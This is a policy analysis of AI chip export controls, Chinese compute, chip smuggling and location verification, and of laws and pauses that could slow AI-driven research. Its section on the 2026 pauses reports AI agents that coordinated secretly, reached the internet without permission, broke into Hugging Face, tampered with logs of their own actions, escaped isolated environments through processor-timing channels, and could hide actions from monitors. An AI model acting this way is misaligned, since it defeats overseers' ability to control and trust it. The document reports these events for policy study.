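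The restriction on EDA tools lasted forty days, which is too short to show how losing them affects chip development. Detailed design of an accelerator takes nine months or more, and a company that already had the software could generally keep using it until its licence ran out, though without updates or technical support. There are no public figures on how many Chinese projects the restriction delayed.

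The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, which cut it off from American companies that make chip design (EDA) software. Huawei has since designed several generations of phone processors and AI accelerators. In 2023 it announced that it and Chinese partners had developed design tools for chips at 14 nanometres and above, a manufacturing process several generations old. A large company can therefore keep designing chips for years without new American tools. However, Huawei is unusually rich and skilled, and it might have designed better chips faster with full access.

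The 2025 restriction worked as leverage, since China promised to release minerals in return for its removal. But a control that a government is willing to trade away can't interrupt a feedback loop for long, and the government can get more for lifting a control that hurts the other side more. Beijing still has its own leverage. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the November 2026 rule.

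### How much computing power does China have?

In 2025 Epoch AI collected public reports on large groups of AI chips. The United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in these groups and China about 15 per cent. Epoch thought its list covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and Chinese companies have become more secretive about their data centres, so China's true share could be quite different. Epoch also counted chips by location, so China's share leaves out chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia, even though they are just as useful for training a model.

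Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make at most 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year. If all of them were 910Cs, the best model then available, they would provide about as much computing power as 154,000 H100s. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who supports the controls, estimated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) that Huawei would produce 5 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 4 per cent as much in 2026. Both estimates rely on assumptions about how many wafers Chinese fabs process and how many of the resulting chips work, because Huawei doesn't publish these figures.

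Taiwan's TSMC made many of Huawei's chips. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million of them through front companies. A 910C combines two such chips, so this would be enough for about a million 910Cs, or five years of production at the rate Kessler gave. This weakens both sides' preferred evidence, because Huawei's sales in 2024 and 2025 are a poorer guide to China's manufacturing ability than they appear, and the controls failed to stop one of the largest transfers they were meant to prevent. BIS introduced its customer checks for fabs in January 2025, a few months after the transfers were discovered.

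Huawei compensates for slower chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of its 910C chips and has about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's GB200 system with 72 GPUs, according to a 2025 analysis by the research company SemiAnalysis. Huawei's system uses nearly four times as much electricity, so it does less than half as much computing per watt. China builds power plants quickly, so this is a smaller problem there than it would be in the United States.

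The controls on equipment appear to have held back manufacturing more firmly. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, can't buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. TechInsights cut open Huawei phone processors made by SMIC and found a 7-nanometre process in 2023 and, in late 2025, a more advanced one that still packed transistors less tightly than TSMC's 5-nanometre process. TSMC had begun mass production at 7 nanometres in 2018 and at 5 nanometres in 2020, so SMIC was at least five years behind. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but it had not yet produced a working chip.

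Memory may limit China's AI chip production more than processors do. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that CXMT, China's main maker of ordinary computer memory, could supply about two million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026. That would be enough for about 250,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, which need eight stacks each. CXMT was still preparing to produce HBM3, which SK Hynix had begun mass-producing in 2022. Huawei has announced its own HBM, which could ease the shortage if the company can make enough.

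### Months behind, on fewer chips

Epoch AI measured how long Chinese models took to match each new high score by an American model on its Capabilities Index. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the delay averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. Using outside data, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) estimated the gap between the best open and closed models at four to eight months. Chinese companies make many of the leading open models, though the comparison isn't strictly between countries.

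If effective compute at the frontier grows tenfold a year, as Davidson and colleagues estimated, a seven-month delay corresponds to about a fourfold difference in effective compute. That is close to the fivefold difference between the two countries' shares in Epoch's data, though national totals don't show how much compute each laboratory used for its best model.

These measurements can't isolate the effect of the controls. ChatGPT came out seven weeks after the first rule, so there is no useful record of the gap before the controls. Chinese laboratories can also train their models on the answers of American ones, a method called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale with Claude. Distillation can help a laboratory catch up with fewer chips, but it helps less with overtaking the model being copied. Benchmarks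 may also understate the gap, because a company with too few chips can release an excellent model and still be unable to serve many users or run many AI researchers.

### Did scarcity make Chinese laboratories more efficient?

Critics often argue that the controls backfired by forcing Chinese laboratories to invent more efficient methods. The best evidence for this is that DeepSeek's engineers designed the V3 model's routing around the slow links of the H800, which an unrestricted laboratory would have had less reason to do.

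But this workaround mainly recovered speed that the controls had taken away. DeepSeek also saved computing power with methods that would have helped on any chip, such as 8-bit training. Google researchers had published work on mixture-of-experts models years before the controls. American laboratories are also short of computing power, so they have the same reason to save it.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese publication 36Kr in July 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than money. He also estimated that Chinese laboratories needed up to four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because their training methods and use of data were each about half as efficient. If he was right, nearly two years of scarcity had not yet made Chinese laboratories more efficient than their competitors. DeepSeek-V3 came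 out five months later and may have closed much of that gap.

Later statements also describe the shortage of compute as a handicap. DeepSeek's December 2025 paper on its V3.2 model attributes the model's narrower world knowledge to using less training compute than the leading closed models. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI could devote huge amounts of compute to research on the next generation, while serving customers used up most of his team's compute. This is particularly relevant to the software loop, which depends on compute left over for experiments. Executives who want more chips have a reason to emphasise the shortage, but these complaints came with specific technical explanations.

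It is hard to tell whether chip scarcity made Chinese laboratories more efficient, because nobody can observe the same laboratories with unlimited chips. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that DeepSeek-V3 cost about as much to train as the normal trend would predict for a model that matched American ones from seven to ten months earlier. Amodei supports the controls and competes with DeepSeek, but researchers could use his argument to design a fair test, comparing how quickly efficiency improved at Chinese laboratories and at Western ones of similar size and budget. Faster improvement in China after 2022 would be evidence that scarcity had helped.

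Even if chip scarcity did help DeepSeek, it might not narrow the gap with American laboratories, because DeepSeek publishes its methods and one with ten times as many chips can use them too. Scarcity in one country could therefore speed up the software loop everywhere.

### Smuggled, rented and stockpiled chips

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The range is very wide because the estimate combines news reports of individual cases with other indirect evidence. The central estimate is 140,000 chips, close to Huawei's entire output for 2025 by Kessler's figures. A later *Financial Times* investigation found that $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in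 three months, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

In October 2026, Nvidia called the known diversion of chips "insignificant" and very small compared with the capacity China already has (Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026)). The statement covers only diversion that authorities and journalists have found, so we can't use it to estimate how much they missed.

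Prosecutors have brought some large cases. Singapore charged three men with fraud, reportedly over chips that ended up at DeepSeek. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, in which a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty. In March 2026 it charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro over a scheme that it said involved about $2.5 billion of servers. The Singapore company Megaspeed is under criminal investigation and says it complied with the law.

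Renting chips abroad may have given Chinese companies more computing power than smuggling, and for much of the period it seemed to be legal. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips after BIS tightened its rules on China. In 2023, BIS barred exports "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not state that this included renting out the chips. In the November 2026 rule, BIS claimed that the ban had always covered renting. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the agency's statements about earlier deals "contestable".

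The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the new rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion of data-centre revenue next year, according to UA.News' *Nvidia stops sales of advanced AI chips in China*. Nvidia's licensed sales to China were running at less than $10 billion a year. The comparison suggests that the overseas route was much larger than the licensed one, although some of the lost revenue would come from data centres that don't serve Chinese companies, because the rule also requires licences for other buyers in several countries.

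The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that a recent study found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models that suggest their developers trained them on Blackwell chips. This evidence doesn't depend on informants or shipping records, but it can't show where the chips were, so it doesn't distinguish smuggled chips from rented ones.

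Companies also bought ahead of each new rule. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 49 per cent in the second quarter of 2024, as Chinese fabs ordered the older lithography machines they were still allowed to import. ASML now expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue in 2026, according to Eastland. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung's HBM, four months before BIS restricted it. Such stockpiles delay a control's effect by a year or more, and people who evaluate the control early can easily mistake the delay for failure.

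### Can BIS enforce its rules?

BIS is small for the amount of trade it oversees. Grunewald and Fist noted in 2025 that it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia. Its staff also have competing tasks. Kessler pressed them to approve H200 sales to China faster, according to three unnamed people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

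Unclear rules make enforcement harder. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese companies may have bought Blackwell chips without licences in the preceding 18 months, though Trump administration officials disputed that the rules had ever had a gap. Foreign governments may help somewhat. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

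The Chip Security Act would let chips help verify their own location. A trusted server at a known location sends a signal to a chip, which replies with proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away. The method doesn't reveal the chip's exact position or the data it is processing.

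*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Washington research institute IAPS, estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cites a higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each. The maximum, $12.5 million a year, is roughly what Nvidia's data-centre business takes in every 15 minutes.

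It is now hard to argue that tracking chips is infeasible. The chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia has not confirmed this, but on 30 November it announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show American auditors where chips are.

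A stronger objection is that buyers may choose Huawei if they expect American chips to spy on them. In Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, a technology industry group argues that foreign customers already worry about the security of American products, and that a version of the bill raised the possibility of checking what a chip is being used for. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill can't be used to require a kill switch or any other mechanism that limits a chip's function.

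Location checks also have practical limits. They reveal little while a chip is in transit or in a warehouse, according to IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, which recommends combining them with inspections. The bill may not require location checks at all, because it lets the Commerce Department accept audits or company statements instead. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticises the March 2026 version for giving exporters up to a year to comply and for not requiring surprise inspections. The original bill gave them 180 days. Even perfect location checks would only tell BIS that a chip had gone missing, and officials would still have to act on that.

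### Do controls build up a rival?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued for years that the controls hurt the United States. In April 2026, he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). In this view, every chip Nvidia can't sell in China becomes a sale for Huawei, which spends the money on better chips. Chinese developers write their software for those chips instead of for CUDA, and eventually Huawei's chips and the software written for them compete with Nvidia around the world.

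Several of these steps have begun. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero, and James reports that domestic chips now lead there. China set up a third national chip investment fund in 2024, with 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion). In October 2025, a few months after the EDA restriction, a company linked to Huawei presented its own chip design software.

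However, China began this effort before the controls, creating its first national chip fund in 2014 and announcing targets for replacing foreign technology in 2015. Its reluctance to accept H200s is also evidence against Huang's argument, because it suggests Beijing would have protected Huawei even if Washington had allowed more sales. Nvidia's defenders can reply that Beijing distrusts American suppliers because Washington has cut it off so often. Both explanations are plausible, and the H200 episode doesn't show which is right.

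The argument also applies better to finished chips than to manufacturing equipment. Extra revenue helps Huawei hire engineers and improve its software, but Huawei still can't buy an extreme ultraviolet machine from ASML. As long as SMIC and CXMT can't expand quickly, some of the demand Nvidia leaves behind will go unmet instead of financing a rival.

When BIS restricted overseas data centres in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". Together with the statements from DeepSeek and Alibaba, this is good evidence that a shortage of computing power is holding Chinese developers back. It doesn't show that the controls slow AI worldwide. Nvidia expects no overall loss of revenue from the new rule because other customers are waiting for the same chips.

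The disagreement depends partly on how soon AI can speed up its own development. If the software loop becomes self-sustaining within a few years, a chip shortage then could matter far more than Huawei's market share in 2035. If that takes decades, or never happens, China will have time to build the industry Huang warns about, and the lead the controls protect today will matter much less.

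## Can AI-driven research be slowed on chips already installed?

A developer can stop AI-driven research on its own chips within days, and OpenAI did so in September 2026. Governments have less control. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have laws requiring developers to examine some risks of their models, but none of these laws limits how much research AI may do or how fast. Developers could agree to slow down together, but competition law discourages this, and they have no reliable way to check on one another.

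### Research behind closed doors

A laboratory can use an unreleased model, running on chips it already owns or rents, to improve its next model. The software loop can therefore continue without anything crossing a border or going on sale. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered those six months.

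When a company releases a model, users report problems, researchers test it and competitors study it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that internal use produces none of these signals. Internal models can also have fewer restrictions than public ones. Staff often use versions that comply with any request, and a company can let such a model change its code or start training runs.

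There may be no clear moment when a model goes into service. Kwon and Casper give the example of a company that assesses a system in January, then retrains it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system's abilities may be very different, although no single change was large enough to trigger a new assessment.

Outsiders could miss even a large acceleration. The policy analyst Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that AI already improves faster than most people can follow, so they might not notice if it sped up further.

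Only a few companies have both the leading models and enough chips to run large numbers of AI researchers. This helps regulators with the software loop, because a government could put inspectors in every one of these companies.

### What a government could require

**Reporting** is the mildest option. Chan and colleagues want developers to give governments and auditors standard figures on what share of research AI does, how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing and how research spending is divided. These figures could give early warning of an acceleration but wouldn't slow it.

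**Limits on companies' internal use of AI models** would target the feedback loop directly. A government could require safety tests and monitoring before a model does research, or cap the number of chips that run AI researchers. The cap would become less effective as better software let each chip run more of them. Companies could also dispute what counts as research, because an agent that fixes a bug in a product may be improving the code that trains the next model.

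**Conditions on training runs** could include a limit on how much more capable a new model may be. A rule might allow each developer to gain five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index every six months. Unlike a cap on training compute, this limit wouldn't weaken as algorithms improved. But nobody knows a model's score until it is at least partly trained, and a developer could make an internal model look weaker by testing it badly.

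**Outside evaluators** could test models before a company uses them internally, or could work inside the company. Chan and colleagues compare this with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps inspectors at power plants, and the federal agency that supervises national banks. An evaluator with access to records of each chip's activity could confirm that a laboratory had paused. Governments could also arrange with data-centre operators to stop particular research jobs in an emergency, which would affect installed chips immediately.

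**Agreed limits on pace** would apply the same rule to several developers, so none would fall behind the others by following it. The other measures could provide evidence of compliance.

### Does the EU AI Act cover internal models?

The EU AI Act applies to companies that put AI systems or models on the EU market, and to those that put AI systems "into service" there. It doesn't specify whether this includes a model used only inside the company that developed it. Pistillo calls this an open question.

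Under the EU AI Act, putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". A laboratory that connects a model to its tools and gives the resulting system to its engineers in Paris could meet this definition. The specific duties for general-purpose models apply only once a model is on the market, but under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model counts as on the market when its developer builds it into a system that goes into service.

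The same recital makes an exception for models that a company uses only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A laboratory could argue that its research agents qualify. Regulators could reply that research on the next commercial model is essential to a product. That reply seems stronger if the laboratory sells the models its agents help to build, but it is untested.

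The Act also exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this exemption covers projects such as studies of how models work, but not speeding up the development of commercial models.

Even a broad reading leaves a geographical gap. If engineers in California use an unreleased model on servers in Texas, and nothing it produces goes to Europe, the company isn't using the model in the EU.

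The Act has more influence over models that a developer intends to sell in Europe. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable ones have had to assess and reduce serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of such risks. Companies that sign it promise to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. But each company sets its own risk levels and doesn't have to submit a detailed report on a model until it goes on the market.

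### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). It covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025), roughly what 32,000 H100s can do in three months at 40 per cent of their rated 16-bit speed. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

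These developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how they review risks before using a model "extensively internally" and how they manage the risk that an internal model escapes oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

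SB 53 doesn't define "extensively". It also limits catastrophic risk to certain single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. A developer could therefore report on such risks without revealing that AI did 90 per cent of its research.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how narrow SB 53's reporting duty is. According to Chan and colleagues, about 1,200 of the company's agents were supposed to work separately on hacking tests but coordinated through an improvised message board. They reached the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with records of their own actions. Loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" under the law only if it causes death or injury. Deceiving the developer to avoid monitoring can also count, but only if it materially increases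 catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The tampering might qualify, since a hacking test isn't designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI's lawyers could dispute that it materially increased catastrophic risk.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The safety frameworks it requires must also cover risks from internal use (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). A new office in the state's financial regulator can write more detailed rules, which could define "extensively".

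Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits. The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin only in 2028.

Under a version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before its final passage, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer and gets access to all the material it reasonably needs. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied with the law, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days. An auditor could find that a company had skipped a review it promised to do before using a model internally.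 But the audit would check whether the company had followed its own framework, and that framework does not have to limit the pace of research.

The table compares the three laws. The details for Illinois come partly from the earlier version of its bill.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
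| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Every three months | Every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Developers must file a statement identifying themselves | No | Yes | Yes |

All three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the laws similar enough to form a national standard in practice, because the leading developers operate in all three states.

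The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in Congress in September 2025, would give the government stronger powers to obtain information by letting the Energy Department demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. Kwon and Casper point out two weaknesses. Officials would have to know which company to ask, and the bill's ban on deploying a model without complying applies only to models that leave the developer's control.

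### What the 2026 pauses stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their own work in 2026 after AI agents had reached computer systems outside their tests.

| Pause | What stopped | Duration | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning and the largest planned training run | Two weeks; the largest run stayed on hold until 28 August | Smaller training runs and tests |
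| Anthropic, summer | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Other research |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its leading models | 11 days | Security tests by AI agents |

The August pause at OpenAI followed the Hugging Face incident. Профиль's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* reports that the company used smaller runs to test new safeguards, including a system that monitors its most capable models. This monitoring needs about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models. On a fixed number of chips, that leaves about 17 per cent less computing power for research. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a laboratory makes up the loss in two months.

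In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic described a narrower pause, which covered external cybersecurity evaluations and some of its riskier training. The pause didn't stop the software loop, because AI was still doing 26 per cent of the company's research in August, by Anthropic's own index.

OpenAI's second pause came closest to slowing AI-driven research on installed chips. On 20 September the company found that a research model had used a configuration error to reach the internet. It then stopped reinforcement learning and internal inference on its leading models, including their use as AI researchers. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, both resumed on 1 October. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it improves by about 3 per cent in 11 days, so the pause was too short to have a visible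 effect on AI progress.

OpenAI changed how it trains models after a pause in training. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that its leading models now practise on stored copies of web pages. During the pause, teams of AI agents looked for ways to break out of their isolated environments and found several. In one test, they exchanged information between isolated systems through tiny differences in processor timing.

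Outsiders could check only part of this. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this by late October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

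These pauses show that a large developer can stop its training and its AI researchers quickly, even under strong competitive pressure. They don't show that it would stay stopped for a year, or that its competitors would also stop. Each company also had a practical reason to pause, because its agents were breaking into systems and it needed time to repair its security. A company whose research was speeding up without such an incident would have less reason to stop.

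### Promises to slow down

Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. If three laboratories all prefer a joint pause, but each will stop only after confirming that the other two have, all three will continue until someone provides a way to check.

More public proposals followed, including *Pacing the Frontier*, a July open letter with no legal force. In September, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which calls for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on pace, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Neither company promised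 to limit the speed of its research. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

On 29 September, President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". He has since chosen Jay Clayton to lead a government "Super Intelligence Force".

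The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The agreement doesn't require either government to slow AI development.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their published safety frameworks, so a voluntary promise to pause under certain conditions would become a legal duty if it were in the framework. But the developer could later remove the promise, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

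### When slowing down together is illegal

American competition law bans companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially suspicious of competitors who agree to produce less. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models by six months, customers could argue that the delay denied them better or cheaper products.

A good safety reason might not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful. The companies could argue that their agreement concerns a danger to the whole public and does not affect prices, but they would be taking a serious legal risk.

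European law more explicitly prohibits agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. EU law allows an agreement whose benefits outweigh the harm, but the companies have to prove that consumers get a fair share of those benefits.

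Even a public offer can lead to legal action. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, after its chief executive publicly offered to end a price war if a competitor did too. Anthropic's offer to pause has a very different purpose, and the company wants governments involved, so a case against it seems unlikely.

Governments can remove most of the competition-law risk. If a law required every developer to slow down, they would not need an agreement with each other, and American companies are allowed to lobby for such a law together. The Defense Production Act also lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives the participants a defence against competition lawsuits. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. To use it for AI, the government would have to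 show that slowing research served national defence, which is harder to argue than it was for medical supplies. Competition law does not stop a laboratory from deciding on its own to slow down.

### How could anyone check?

Inspectors can see a large data centre and measure its electricity use, but they can't tell from this whether its chips are serving customers, training a model or running AI systems that do research. Anthropic points out that developers can hide training runs far more easily than governments can hide missile silos, and that chips have many legitimate uses. Developers would also have a strong reason to cheat on a joint pause, because one that secretly continued could take the lead.

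A ban on large training runs would be easier to check than a limit on AI-driven research. In a large run, thousands of chips exchange data constantly for weeks, which leaves a distinctive pattern in the network traffic. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the run, and inspectors could repeat a small part of it to see whether they get the same fingerprint.

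AI researchers are much harder to detect, because running them is inference, just like answering customers' questions. Even a small violation could matter. If a laboratory's chips could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, as in the earlier estimate for OpenAI, secretly using 1 per cent of the chips would provide the equivalent of 200,000. Inspectors would therefore need records of what the models were doing and a way to tell whether those records were complete.

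Those records contain the laboratory's most valuable secrets. A company won't want evaluators to carry its methods to a competitor, and a government will be even less willing to admit another country's inspectors. Independent evaluators could reduce the risk to companies by working on site and reporting only whether a developer complied. For inspections between countries, both governments would have to trust the evaluators and their equipment.

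Countries have solved similar problems before. For example, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's missile sites. But Anthropic notes that such inspection systems took decades to build, and that a pause would also need rules on what triggers it, what ends it and who decides.

Mistrust makes an agreement harder, especially for the United States and China. Chan and colleagues warn that AI could turn a small military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, and that rivals might threaten to act before that happens. Each government would therefore worry about being cheated and about appearing to cheat. Incident reports, shared warning signs and joint exercises could build some trust before the two sides attempt a binding limit. The new talks could be a first step.

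### The case against slowing down

Slower research could delay medical cures and other benefits. For example, patients might wait an extra year for a cancer treatment that AI would have helped to find. One reply is that a limit on AI-driven research would still let people use existing models, which they have barely begun to apply. Anthropic expects major changes even if AI stopped improving today. In the first weeks of one project, its Mythos Preview model found more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities.

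A slowdown could also delay research that makes AI safer. Anthropic had a group of AI agents work on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97 per cent of the performance gap between the two models, while two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. The result didn't transfer well to full-size models, but it suggests that a ban on AI-driven research might prevent some progress on safety. Regulators could exempt safety research, but it would be hard to separate from other work because the same agents and methods can serve both.

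If only American laboratories paused, competitors might catch up. Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average, so a pause of that length could erase the American lead. The gap would probably close more slowly than that, because Chinese developers have fewer chips and learn partly from American models, and they would have no new ones to learn from during the pause. Anthropic agrees that a pause by one laboratory would mostly change who is ahead, and that a slowdown could make everyone less safe if it let the least careful developers catch up.

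Research might also speed up suddenly after a pause. If the supply of chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year, laboratories would have about 60 per cent more computing power after a six-month pause in research. They could then run more AI researchers and larger experiments. A gradual limit on the pace of research would avoid a sudden restart, but it would have to last longer than a pause to provide the same extra time.

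Chan and colleagues warn that a government with the power to slow AI research could use it to hold back every company except a favoured one. Published thresholds, equal treatment and review by courts would make this harder. Leaving research alone has a similar risk, because the first company or state to reach an intelligence explosion could gain more power than existing institutions can control. Supporters and opponents of a slowdown therefore both have to explain what would restrain whoever gains power under their approach.
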